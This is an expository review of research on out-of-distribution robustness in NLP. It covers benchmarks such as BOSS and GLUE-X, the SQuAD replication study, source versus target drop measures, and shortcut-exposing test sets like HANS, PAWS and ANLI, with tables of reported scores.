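Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argued that most earlier tests were too easy to show whether robustness was improving. They also criticised GLUE-X for choosing datasets mainly by popularity. Their benchmark, BOSS, covers five tasks, each with one training dataset and three test datasets. Its code page, *ood nlp*, lists three principles for choosing them: the training dataset should teach the task well, the datasets for a task should differ from one another, and the shifts should be challenging.

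Yuan and colleagues considered seven datasets for sentiment analysis: two collections of Amazon reviews, Yelp, IMDb, SST (the source of SST-2), SemEval (tweets), and DynaSent, whose makers looked for sentences that existing models would misclassify. They chose one of the Amazon collections for training because it is large and covers 29 kinds of product. They kept only reviews with one, three or five stars, which they labeled negative, neutral and positive. The final training set had 10,000 reviews for each label.

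The candidate test sets for BOSS were compared using SimCSE, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. SST and IMDb had a similarity of 84.6 out of 100, so including both would add little variety. A model fine-tuned on the Amazon reviews then scored 92.7 on IMDb, higher than its 90.9 on Amazon itself, and 75.2 on SST. BOSS includes SST and leaves out IMDb. Its other two test sets are SemEval, where the model scored 49.9, and DynaSent, where it scored 47.4.

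The model scored almost twice as high on IMDb as on DynaSent, although IMDb was less similar to the Amazon reviews used for training (36.7, against 57.3 for DynaSent). One reason is that IMDb has no neutral reviews. A model trained on three labels has to distinguish only clear praise from clear criticism there, while on DynaSent it also has to recognise neutral sentences, and a three-star product review may be a poor guide to those. Yang and colleagues, who measured distances between the datasets in GLUE-X, report the more intuitive pattern of larger losses on more distant data. The BOSS example shows that this pattern has large exceptions, so measuring the distance between texts cannot replace testing the model.

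The table gives the results of ordinary fine-tuning on all five tasks. The scores are accuracies, except for the last two tasks, which use F1. Named entity recognition means finding the names of people, organisations, places and so on in a text.

| Task | Training dataset and in-domain score | Scores on the three test datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon reviews, 90.9 | DynaSent 47.4, SemEval tweets 49.9, SST 75.2 |
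| Toxic comments | Civil Comments, 87.2 | AdvCivil 57.5, Implicit Hate 63.8, ToxiGen 68.8 |
| NLI | MultiNLI, 89.4 | ANLI 36.2, ContractNLI 37.1, WANLI 63.3 |
| Named entities | Few-NERD, 79.9 | CoNLL 69.1, E-NER (legal text) 48.0, WNUT (user posts) 45.5 |
| Extractive question answering | SQuAD, 93.1 | AdversarialQA 51.2, NewsQA 63.8, SearchQA 37.5 |

Several of these losses are very large. The model scores 36.2% on ANLI, whose hypotheses people wrote to fool existing models, while guessing among the three NLI labels would score about 33%. The result for tweets is the most relevant to a company that wants to reuse a classifier trained on reviews. Accuracy fell from about 91% on reviews to 50% on tweets, where guessing would also score about 33%.

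A larger fine-tuned model, T5 with 3 billion parameters, recovered some of the loss. It scored only 1.2 points higher on MultiNLI but 9.8 points higher on ANLI. It gained 6.3 points on AdversarialQA but lost 2.7 on SearchQA. Yuan and colleagues also varied model size, training time and the amount of data to see how in-domain and out-of-domain scores are related, and found three patterns.

### Training methods meant to improve robustness

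All three benchmarks have also served to test whether a different way of training makes a model more robust. Yuan and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with five such methods:

- EDA creates extra training examples by making small random edits, such as swapping or deleting words.
- FreeLB adds small disturbances to the numbers that represent the words, chosen to make the model's task harder.
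- Label smoothing trains the model towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct label.
- Focal loss gives more weight to examples that the model finds difficult.
- The ensemble method trains the main model alongside one that relies on known shortcuts, so that the main model has less reason to learn them.

FreeLB did best, beating ordinary fine-tuning on nine of the 15 out-of-domain datasets, with an average gain of about 0.9 points over all 15. It raised the AdvCivil score by 6.1 points but lowered the CoNLL score by 2.4 and the tweet score by 2.0. The ensemble method did worst. Its accuracy on the Amazon reviews fell from 90.9% to 50.7%, and it helped only on the tweets. Yuan and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning remains a strong baseline and that no method works consistently, even across the datasets for one task.

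Some figures in the June 2023 preprint look like mistakes. The ensemble method has the same score, 17.79, on two different NLI datasets, and EDA has the same four scores as ordinary fine-tuning on toxic comments. Another table gives different scores for ordinary fine-tuning on toxic comments, although its caption presents them as the same results. Label smoothing improves on the first set of scores on only one of the three new toxicity datasets, AdvCivil, and by less than half a point, but it improves on the second set on all three, with a gain of 7 points on AdvCivil. The text also lists T5-base as the model for most tasks, but the sentiment scores match those listed elsewhere for T5-large.

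The evidence against these methods is therefore weaker for toxic comments than for the other tasks. Yuan and colleagues repeat in the abstract of the NeurIPS version, published later that year, that the five methods bring no significant improvement overall.

Results from the MRQA competition independently support that view. One team trained a second network to guess which dataset a question came from, and trained the question-answering model to make this guess difficult, so that the model would ignore whatever is peculiar to one dataset. This raised the out-of-domain F1 of BERT Base by 1.9 points but that of BERT Large by only 0.4. Two teams added NLI as a second training task. One gained 0.7 points on development questions, and the other, Baidu, saw no improvement in its best model. Apple's team translated training examples into another language and back to reword them, but this did not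 help during development. The team gained up to 1.5 points on the new datasets by also training on passages that did not contain the answer. This made training more like testing, where most systems split long passages into pieces and some pieces do not contain the answer.

Yang and colleagues tried linear probing before fine-tuning. They first trained only the new output layer, keeping the pretrained weights frozen, and then fine-tuned the whole model. Research on images had suggested that this protects the pretrained representations, which fine-tuning from the start can distort. On MultiNLI, this approach did slightly better out of domain than fine-tuning alone. The evidence is thin, because the researchers show this benefit for only one model, RoBERTa-base, on one task.

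Linear probing without the second step gave low accuracy on both old and new data. One MRQA team also froze BERT Base's weights but trained a more elaborate network on top. Its system scored an F1 of 56.1 on the new datasets, compared with 58.5 for the fine-tuned BERT Base baseline. Freezing a BERT-style model preserves what it learned in pretraining, but in these experiments the frozen models did worse at the task in every domain.

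### What choosing hard test sets costs

Yuan and colleagues partly chose their test datasets by training a model and seeing where it failed. This is reasonable for a benchmark meant to track progress, because a test on which every model scores 93% cannot show much improvement. But the average drop in score on such datasets overstates the drop a user should expect from a typical change of domain. If BOSS had kept IMDb instead of SST, for example, its average out-of-domain score for sentiment would have been 63 rather than 57.

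The drop in accuracy on new datasets depends greatly on which datasets a benchmark selects, as the two benchmarks that train on MultiNLI show. In GLUE-X, T5-large dropped 12 points, from 88.8% in domain to 76.4% on the new datasets. In BOSS, a T5 model with almost the same in-domain accuracy dropped 44 points, from 89.4% to an average of 45.5%. By comparison, the best and worst of the 19 models in GLUE-X were only 8 points apart on the new NLI datasets.

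BOSS also mixes different kinds of difficulty. E-NER and ContractNLI come from legal documents, so they test an ordinary change of domain. ANLI, AdversarialQA and DynaSent contain examples collected because existing models got them wrong. Yuan and colleagues made AdvCivil, one of the toxic comment test sets, by adding typing errors and distracting sentences to existing comments. Three people then removed examples that no longer made sense or no longer fitted their label. A model could do badly on any of these last four sets without having trouble with a new topic, source or style.

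In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) reviewed 177 papers from 2020 to 2022 and selected 101 combinations of training and test data that researchers were already using. They then fine-tuned 19 models with between 60 million and 13 billion parameters. In 14 of the combinations with an out-of-domain test set, at least one model scored above 90% in domain and lost no more than 3 points on the out-of-domain data. Often a small model met both criteria. Gupta and colleagues see little value in using these 14 for further robustness research.

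This supports the complaint by Yuan and colleagues that some popular tests had become too easy. It also shows that large losses are far from inevitable. But the criterion is generous, since only one of the 19 models has to succeed, and a developer might not have known in advance which model to choose.

Success also varied by task. No question-answering model scored above 90 F1 in domain and similarly out of domain, and performance still fell substantially in almost all the combinations for paraphrases and for checking claims against evidence. The classification results below 44% all came from test sets designed to be difficult. Gupta and colleagues warn that these test sets may not reflect ordinary shifts, such as a change of genre, and recommend that researchers state which kind of shift they are testing.

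A developer who wants to predict the loss on a particular kind of text should therefore give little weight to any of these benchmarks' averages. The result for the most similar pair of datasets is more informative, as long as the labels mean the same thing in both.

### Newer tests

Researchers still assemble tests from existing datasets. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes BOSS as a notable attempt at a more demanding and comprehensive test. *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026), a study of small models that learn from larger ones, trains models on SST-2 and tests them on tweets, product reviews, business reviews and financial text. For NLI, it trains on MultiNLI and tests on SNLI and HANS. The collection is new, but most of its datasets are more than seven years old. Like BOSS, it groups a change of domain with a diagnostic test set.

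The age of the datasets matters more for recent models than it did for BERT. Yuan and colleagues, who also tested prompted models, noted that it was unclear which of their datasets were out of domain for systems pretrained on much of the web. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) explicitly assumes that its two test datasets are out of distribution for the models, an example of what Hupkes and colleagues call an assumed shift.

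Another approach is to alter an existing dataset. *aiXamine* (2025), which describes a service for testing the safety of language models, uses 9,592 sentences based on the development set of SST-2, a sentiment dataset. Some have individual words replaced, such as "do" with "doth", and others are paraphrased entirely in a different style. *LANTERN* (2026) uses noisy and transformed versions of four knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, including MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions.

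Unlike combining different datasets, rewriting the sentences in one dataset changes the style while keeping the topic and the annotators' conventions the same. The original and rewritten sentences should also have the same label, so the difference between a model's scores on them measures the effect of the new style. However, the shift is artificial, since few users will need to classify film reviews written in imitation Elizabethan English. Pretraining data also remains a concern, because SST-2 has been public for years and a model that has seen a sentence with its label may still recognise it after a few words have changed.

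## Telling a shift in domain from a harder test set

Benchmarks that combine existing datasets mostly report source drops, the differences between a model's score on its training domain and its scores on new domains. These drops do not distinguish poor transfer from a harder test. Researchers have tried to separate the two by repeating one dataset's collection procedure on new text and measuring how well people do on it. They have also trained a second model on the new domain and compared the first model's score there with the second's.

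### Repeating SQuAD's procedure on new text

Miller, Krauth and colleagues used the first design in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. They built four new test sets for SQuAD, one each from Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products, with roughly 8,000 to 10,000 questions per set. SQuAD's creators supplied their original code, and Miller and colleagues matched the new passages to the old ones in length. They hired crowdworkers through the same marketplace as SQuAD, with the same instructions, interface and time per task. For each paragraph, one worker wrote up to five questions and at least two others answered them.

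Keeping the procedure fixed makes results easier to interpret than those from benchmarks such as MRQA, where the passages, question style and annotators all change together. For example, humans score 10 F1 points lower on NewsQA than on SQuAD, so a model that also scores lower on NewsQA has not necessarily transferred badly.

Miller and colleagues ran more than 100 models submitted to the SQuAD leaderboard, with their original weights and settings. To get a strong human baseline, the graduate students and postdocs among the authors practised on 500 training questions to learn how much detail SQuAD's answers include, then answered about 1,000 questions from each new set and from SQuAD's development set.

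| New test set | Average model's drop in F1 | BERT's drop | Human drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 11.5 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 11.9 | 3.0 |

People's scores fell by about 3 points on Reddit and Amazon, hardly more than on the new Wikipedia passages, where the domain had not changed. The models' scores fell far more. BERT Large scored 80.8 on the Amazon questions, while people scored 92.1.

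Some models had odd results that the averages don't show. XLNet had the highest SQuAD score of all the models, but on New York Times text it lost nearly 10 points of F1 and 40 points of exact match. Other versions of XLNet lost much less, and standardising the punctuation did not eliminate the drop. A fault in one system can therefore look like a general failure to handle newspaper text.

### Overfitting to the old test set

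A model can also lose points on a new test because its old score was too high. Teams had competed on SQuAD's test set for years and kept the methods that scored well, which might have fitted their models to those particular questions. To separate this effect from the others, Miller and colleagues used a formula from Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*

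Let L be a model's loss, which is higher when its answers are worse. S is the old set of test questions and D the distribution they came from, while S′ and D′ are the new set and its distribution. The increase in loss then has three parts:

L(S′) − L(S) = [L(D) − L(S)] + [L(D′) − L(D)] + [L(S′) − L(D′)]

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the amount by which repeated use of the old test set has inflated the model's score. The second is the distribution gap, the effect of moving to a different distribution of passages and questions. The third is sampling error, which arises because the new questions are only a sample from their distribution. On the new Wikipedia set, the 95% confidence intervals averaged about 0.6 F1 points on either side of a model's score, so sampling error cannot explain a drop of 14 points.

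Scores dropped only slightly on the new Wikipedia set, with 95% of the models within 2.7 points of their old result. A large drop would have suggested overfitting, because the new set comes from nearly the same distribution as SQuAD. Scores on the new questions also kept rising with scores on the old ones, in close to a straight line, whereas overfitting should have made the new scores level off.

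The better models lost slightly more, with losses rising from 0.7 points for BiDAF, an early model, to 2.7 for XLNet. But people also lost 2.7 points, and they had not been competing on the old test set, so slightly harder questions could explain the difference. A similar comparison between SQuAD's development and test sets revealed three models with inflated development scores, because their developers had trained them directly on the development questions.

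Repeating a procedure does not guarantee an equally difficult test. Recht and colleagues closely followed the original procedure for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and still found accuracy drops of 11% to 14%. The small drop on the new Wikipedia set is therefore important evidence that Miller and colleagues reproduced SQuAD well. Most of the much larger drops on Reddit and Amazon are thus part of the distribution gap, although that gap still includes any extra difficulty of the new text.

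### Checking whether the new questions were harder

Miller and colleagues reweighted the models' SQuAD scores to test several explanations based on difficulty. Suppose a model scores 100 on questions whose answers are noun phrases and 75 on questions whose answers are places. If each type makes up half of the test, its overall score is 87.5. If places make up 70% of a new test, its overall score should fall to 82.5, even if the model handles each type as well as before.

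The actual loss on Reddit was 14.0 F1 points. Changes in the types of answer predicted a loss of only 2 to 3 points, and differences in how closely a question's grammar matched the passage predicted 1.9. The researchers also labelled 192 questions from each set by the type of reasoning required. Questions that needed world knowledge to connect their wording to the passage made up 8% of the SQuAD sample, 20% of the Reddit sample and 19% of the Amazon sample. However, reweighting by type of reasoning explained almost none of the loss. Removing faulty questions and answers from the Amazon set changed the average score by less than 0.1 points.

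Ambiguity did matter somewhat. When all the crowdworkers gave the same answer to a question, the models lost proportionally less on the new text.

Reweighting accounts only for the kinds of difficulty that someone has labeled. The human scores are stronger evidence because they reflect anything that makes a question hard for people, including ambiguous wording and inconsistent reference answers. But these people had read many reviews and forum posts, while most of the models had learned the task only from Wikipedia passages. Some Amazon questions might also be easy for people but hard for BERT even after it has trained on thousands of similar ones. Miller and colleagues did not train models on the new domains, so their results do not show how much of the 17.4-point loss such training would recover.

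At least some of the loss is avoidable. Delphi, Apple's entry in the MRQA competition, was trained on five question-answering datasets besides SQuAD and scored higher on Reddit and Amazon than any model trained only on SQuAD. But many other models trained on the same additional data were hardly more robust, and all of them remained well below the human scores.

### The target drop

In the example of the company that classifies tweets, the source drop was 15 points, from 90% on film reviews to 75% on tweets. Suppose the same kind of model scores 80% on tweets after training on tweets. The target drop is measured from this second model's score, so it is 80 − 75 = 5 points.

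Calderon and colleagues use three scores to relate the two measures. SS is the score of a model trained and tested on the source domain, TT is the score of one trained and tested on the target domain, and ST is the score of one trained on the source and tested on the target. Adding and subtracting TT gives:

SS − ST = (TT − ST) + (SS − TT)

source drop = target drop + difference in in-domain scores

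In the example, 10 of the 15 points arise because the classifier does worse on tweets even when it has been trained on them. The other 5 come from the shift in domain.

*Marginalized Denoising Autoencoders for Domain Adaptation* (2012), which predates transformers, calculates a similar measure called "transfer loss" for classifiers of Amazon reviews. The loss is sometimes negative, but this may be because the transferred classifier uses better features, learned from unlabelled reviews in every domain, while the reference is always a simple classifier on word counts. Calderon and colleagues avoid this problem by using the same model for both scores.

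They also name four scenarios according to which of the two drops are positive. The scores in this table come from their invented example.

| Scenario | SS | ST | TT | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | 90 | 75 | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Observed | 90 | 75 | 70 | 15 | −5 |
| Unobserved | 70 | 80 | 90 | −10 | 10 |
| No challenge | 80 | 95 | 90 | −15 | −5 |

In the "observed" scenario, a model's score falls when it moves to the target domain, but a model trained on that domain would score even lower. Calderon and colleagues give mathematics problems as a possible example. A model trained on elementary problems might solve the easy ones in a graduate-level test, while a model trained on graduate problems might learn nothing because they are too difficult.

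The "unobserved" scenario is riskier for users because the score rises and nothing seems wrong. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found an example in Amazon reviews. They trained BERT Base to predict star ratings from reviews in four categories, including books and electronics, and it was 75.4% accurate on new reviews from those categories. On pet supplies it scored 76.8%, but a model trained on pet supplies scored 78.8%. On clothing it scored 75.2%, a source drop of 0.2 points that looks like almost perfect transfer, but a model trained on clothing scored 83.0%, so the target drop was 7.8 points.

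### Every domain as source and target

To measure both drops, Calderon and colleagues assembled seven tasks with five or six domains each. They trained models on each domain and tested them on all the others. The twelve fine-tuned models included versions of RoBERTa, DeBERTa (a later relative of BERT) and T5. The study also tested nine prompted models, for a total of more than 14,000 combinations of model, setting and domain pair.

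Calderon and colleagues gave each domain within a task the same number of training examples, which prevents a large training set in one domain from making another domain look difficult. For classification tasks, they also gave each domain the same proportions of labels.

The table shows results for RoBERTa Large on the first four tasks and T5 Large on the other three. The first four scores are F1, and the rest measure how similar the generated text is to a reference text.

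| Task and domains | Average in domain | Average out of domain | Average drop | Largest source drop | Largest target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: product and airline reviews | 95.8 | 92.8 | 3.0 | 13.9 | 19.8 |
| NLI: MultiNLI genres | 89.3 | 87.8 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Sentiment about particular features: laptops, restaurants and others | 73.3 | 49.4 | 23.9 | 35.3 | 32.4 |
| Question answering: topics within SQuAD | 82.0 | 81.7 | 0.3 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
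| Writing questions: topics within SQuAD | 77.4 | 77.2 | 0.1 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| Summarising Reddit posts: topics | 62.4 | 61.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| Writing titles for Amazon reviews: product types | 66.5 | 65.2 | 1.3 | 6.8 | 5.1 |

The average source drop and average target drop must be equal in this design, so each task has a single average drop. Each domain's in-domain score is the source reference as often as it is the target reference, so differences in difficulty cancel out. The choice of reference still matters for a single pair of domains, or for a benchmark that always tests on the harder domains.

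Average losses were small on five of the seven tasks, each of which divides a single dataset by topic or genre. The losses were larger on the other two, both in sentiment analysis, for which Calderon and colleagues combined separately collected datasets. Different labelling conventions may therefore have contributed to the larger losses. The target drop does not remove this effect, because only the model trained on the target domain learns that domain's conventions.

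For fine-tuned models, both drops were positive in more than half of the shifts on most tasks. If the three scores were in random order, this would happen in a third of shifts. The "unobserved" scenario was also common, so a developer who watches only for a lower score would miss many cases where training on the target domain would have helped.

Larger fine-tuned models generally had higher scores and smaller drops, especially on classification. More training data from the source domain raised scores in both settings but did not reduce the average drop in classification. For summaries and titles, it made the drop larger.

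### Why the source drop varies more

A model's score on a new domain usually depended more on how difficult that domain was than on how well the model did on its source domain. In NLI, the fine-tuned models' out-of-domain scores had a correlation of 0.82 with in-domain scores on the target domain and −0.28 with in-domain scores on the source domain.

It follows that source drops vary more from pair to pair than target drops do. Across all pairs, SS and TT have the same variance, because they are the same set of scores. Expanding the variances of SS − ST and TT − ST and subtracting therefore gives:

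Var(source drop) − Var(target drop) = 2[Cov(TT, ST) − Cov(SS, ST)]

The right-hand side is positive if the out-of-domain score follows the target's in-domain score more closely than the source's. Source drops did vary more than target drops on all seven tasks, so a study that tests only a few pairs will usually estimate the average loss better with target drops.

Calderon and colleagues also report that the difference in in-domain scores explains 75% to 96% of the variation in source drops on five of the seven tasks. They conclude that a large source drop usually reflects a move to a harder domain. Part of this relationship follows from the definition, since the source drop is the sum of that difference and the target drop. The small variation in target drops on those tasks is more informative.

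This result applies to the mild shifts they chose. For question answering, they kept the share of unanswerable questions at 20% in every topic. When they restored the original shares, which ranged from 5% to 40%, RoBERTa Large's largest target drop rose from 2.5 to 10.6 points, while its average drop rose only from 0.3 to 0.5.

Differences in vocabulary helped predict target drops on some tasks. For fine-tuned models, the correlation between the target drop and the distance between two domains' word frequencies was 0.73 in sentiment analysis but 0.02 in question answering. A developer could calculate this distance without labels, but it is useful only for tasks where it has been shown to predict the drop.

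### Recalculating the 2020 comparison

The target drop can also help assess whether pretraining reduces the loss from a change of domain. Hendrycks and colleagues reported source drops when they compared pretrained transformers with earlier models. But they trained on both domains of several pairs, so their published tables contain all three scores needed for the target drop. The table below is a new calculation from those scores. Some of its source drops differ from the published ones by 0.1 because the published scores are rounded.

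| Training → test domain | Model | Source drop | Difference in in-domain scores | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN → Daily Mail | DocumentQA | 9.3 | 8.2 | 1.1 |
| | BERT Base | 6.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| | RoBERTa | −0.7 | −1.5 | 0.8 |
| IMDb → SST-2 | word2vec ConvNet | 8.0 | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| | BERT Base | 4.2 | −0.1 | 4.3 |
| | RoBERTa | 3.3 | −1.3 | 4.6 |
| SST-2 → IMDb | word2vec ConvNet | 4.3 | −5.7 | 10.0 |
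| | BERT Base | 4.4 | 0.1 | 4.3 |
| | RoBERTa | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Image captions → video captions | word2vec LSTM | 37.4 | −10.2 | 47.6 |
| | BERT Base | 2.3 | −0.6 | 2.9 |
| | RoBERTa | −0.1 | −0.7 | 0.6 |

The news articles, from the ReCoRD dataset, no longer support the claim. DocumentQA, the older system built on GloVe vectors, has a larger source drop than BERT Base from CNN to the Daily Mail, but almost all of that drop comes from the harder test set. Its exact-match score on the Daily Mail is 29.7% after training on CNN and 30.8% after training on the Daily Mail. When the systems are trained on the Daily Mail and tested on CNN, DocumentQA gains 6.1 points and BERT Base gains 3.6, yet their target drops are 2.1 and 1.4. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that the two test sets seemed to differ in difficulty.

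On the film reviews, the result depends on the direction of transfer. From IMDb to SST-2, the word2vec ConvNet and the bag of words both have a target drop of 2.3 points, smaller than those of BERT Base, BERT Large and RoBERTa. One reason is that the ConvNet reaches only 85.3% on SST-2 even when trained on it, so its accuracy has less room to fall. When both are trained on IMDb, RoBERTa still classifies SST-2 better than the ConvNet.

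From SST-2 to IMDb, the pretrained models have a clear advantage in target drop that doesn't show in the source drops. The ConvNet and BERT Base have almost the same source drop, but the ConvNet's target drop is more than twice BERT Base's. The seven older models have target drops between 8.4 and 12.0 points, compared with 1.5 to 4.6 for the three transformers. Averaged over both directions, the older models lose about 6 to 18 points and the transformers 3 to 5, whether measured by source drop or target drop.

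RoBERTa also keeps its advantage over the LSTM in sentence similarity by this measure. The LSTM's loss between the two kinds of caption is even larger, because video captions are easier for a model trained on them. For the shift from headlines to news paraphrases, the measure reduces RoBERTa's drop from 15.8 to 11.3 and the LSTM's from 68.1 to 48.6, so the harder test explains part of both losses but little of the contrast between them.

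Pretraining therefore reduces the loss for sentence similarity and, on average, for film reviews, but not for ReCoRD. A model that guesses on every domain would have a target drop of about zero, so a small drop alone is not enough to recommend a model. The published tables also give only one score per model and test, so differences of about a point mean little.

### The cost of a fair reference

Calculating a target drop requires enough labelled text from the new domain to train and test a model. The company in the example has no labelled tweets, and if it had thousands, it could train on them. The target drop is therefore mainly useful to researchers, or to a company that has labels for some domains and wants to know whether it needs them for others.

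A reference model trained on too little data understates the loss. Partly for this reason, Koh and colleagues don't rule out larger losses on the Amazon categories where they found little or no target drop. Their reference models had at most a million reviews, and some had far fewer, while the transferred model had a million. For other datasets, they saved labels by training the reference model on a mixture of source and target data of about the same total size. Such a model may do worse on the target domain than one that specialises in it, which would also understate the loss.

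A developer with enough labels to test a model but not to train one can still learn something about why performance dropped. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) compares a model's average loss on the same mix of inputs in both domains. If the loss is still higher in the new domain, the relationship between inputs and labels has changed. The rest of the drop comes from a different mix of inputs, such as a larger share of sarcastic or very short messages. This method cannot show whether training on the new domain would make those messages easier for the model.

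## Test sets built to expose shortcuts

A target drop shows that training on the new domain would have helped, but it does not show what the transferred model learned instead of the task, which is often a shortcut. Researchers build diagnostic test sets to find out. A model that relies on a particular shortcut fails on these sets in a recognisable way.

### How word overlap becomes a shortcut

An NLI item might pair the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" with the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", labeled as entailment. A model can get this right by working out who paid whom, or just by noticing that every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. If the two people in the premise are swapped, giving "The actor was paid by the judge", the premise still contains all the hypothesis words but no longer entails the hypothesis. A model that only checks for shared words will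 still answer "entailment".

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), who use this example in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, searched MultiNLI's 392,702 training items and found 2,158 where the shortcut gives the right answer and 261 where it gives the wrong one. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, such as "I don't care" followed by "I care". A model can get these right by learning a second shortcut, that a missing negation means contradiction. That leaves at most 128 items from which it would have to learn that word order matters.

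### HANS

McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to tell the two strategies apart. It tests the word-overlap shortcut and two narrower versions of it. In the first, a model might accept any unbroken run of words from the premise, and conclude from "The doctor near the actor danced" that the actor danced. In the second, it might accept any complete clause, and conclude from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" that the artist slept. For each shortcut, the researchers wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 items from each template.

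The templates in HANS make its sentences simple and repetitive, but they rule out other explanations for a failure. The nouns and verbs all combine plausibly, so a model can't reject a hypothesis because it sounds odd. If an item depends on how a particular verb behaves, that verb occurs at least 50 times in MultiNLI in the relevant constructions. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%.

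BERT Base and three older models, all trained on MultiNLI, were nearly perfect on the HANS items where the shortcuts work and mostly below 10% where they fail. BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI but 0% on the HANS items that swap subject and object. Crowdworkers also found HANS harder than MultiNLI, scoring 76% on it. But they did about equally well on both labels (75% and 77%), so their mistakes don't seem to come from a shortcut. Three linguists averaged 97%.

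BERT probably had the grammatical knowledge it needed. Other tests had shown that it can match verbs to their subjects, so McCoy and colleagues mainly blame the training data. When they added 30,000 new items in the style of HANS to MultiNLI, BERT did very well on HANS. BERT could have memorised the templates, so they left some kinds of item out of the training data and repeated the experiment. BERT handled some of the omitted kinds but got 0% on passive sentences that entail the hypothesis. The training data had included only passives that don't entail it, and BERT had apparently learned a new shortcut from them.

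### One hundred runs of the same training

A single training run is a poor guide to how a model will do on HANS. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT Base on MultiNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small output layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI, but between 5% and 55% on the HANS items where word overlap misleads. The table shows four of the five kinds of item in that group.

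| Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | Lowest accuracy (%) | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 12 | 45 | 72 |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0 | 1 | 4 |

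The earlier score of 0% on swapped subjects and objects was therefore partly bad luck, but the failure on passives was not. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), follow-up work found that the runs that generalized and those that relied on overlap had settled in separate low-loss regions of weight space. Both kinds of solution work equally well on MultiNLI.

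### PAWS and Adversarial NLI

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) tests the same weakness in paraphrase detection, the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. The usual training data, Quora Question Pairs (QQP), contains about 400,000 pairs of questions. Only about 1,000 pairs use exactly the same words, and 80% of those are paraphrases. The researchers therefore created pairs like "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New ...". Their program swapped words of the same type and kept a new sentence only if a language model assigned it about the same probability as the original. Because swapping mostly changes the meaning, they also translated Wikipedia sentences into German and back to get paraphrases with a different word order. Five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept it if at least four agreed.

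BERT scored over 90% on QQP but 33% on the PAWS pairs made from QQP questions. About 31% of these pairs are paraphrases, so BERT did little better than it would have by always answering "paraphrase". Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to its training data raised the PAWS score to 85%. A bag-of-words model learned nothing from the same pairs, which confirms that PAWS tests word order. Topic and source hardly change between QQP and these pairs, so the 33% does not measure how well BERT would handle a new domain.

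Adversarial NLI (ANLI) collects examples that fool a model, rather than targeting any one shortcut. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, showed crowdworkers a passage and a label and asked them to write a hypothesis that fitted the label but would be misclassified by a model. The workers saw the model's prediction after each attempt and could try again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 in later rounds. The test sets contain only items that the model got wrong and whose labels other people confirmed.

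Annotators built ANLI in three rounds. They tried to fool BERT Large in the first round, and in the other two a group of RoBERTa models that had also been trained on data from earlier rounds. The first two rounds used Wikipedia passages, and the third added news, fiction, transcripts and how-to guides. After training on all of ANLI and three other datasets, RoBERTa scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4% on the three rounds, where chance is 33%. Its errors could have many causes, so Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, labelled the development items by hand to find out which kinds of inference they require.

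### What pretraining adds

Larger pretrained models do better on HANS. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues argue in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* that these models learn more from the few training items that contradict the shortcut. They fine-tuned each model for 20 passes through the data instead of the usual three, and averaged the results of five runs.

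| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS (from QQP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base, no pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT Base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT Large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa Large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

BERT Base stopped improving on MultiNLI after about three passes through the training data but kept improving on HANS until about the tenth, because it learned the exceptions more slowly than the other examples. A developer who stops training when the MultiNLI score levels off would miss the later gains on HANS.

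To test their explanation, Tu and colleagues ranked MultiNLI's contradiction and neutral items by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. They removed the items with the most overlap, retrained the models and tested them on HANS. Accuracy fell as they removed more, and with 6.4% of the training data removed, most pretrained models were close to chance. Removing the same number of items at random made no difference. Pretraining was therefore not enough without these exceptions. Nor were the exceptions enough for the BERT that started from random weights, which trained on all of them and still scored 49.9%, but that model was also much worse at MultiNLI, so it may have been too weak to learn them.

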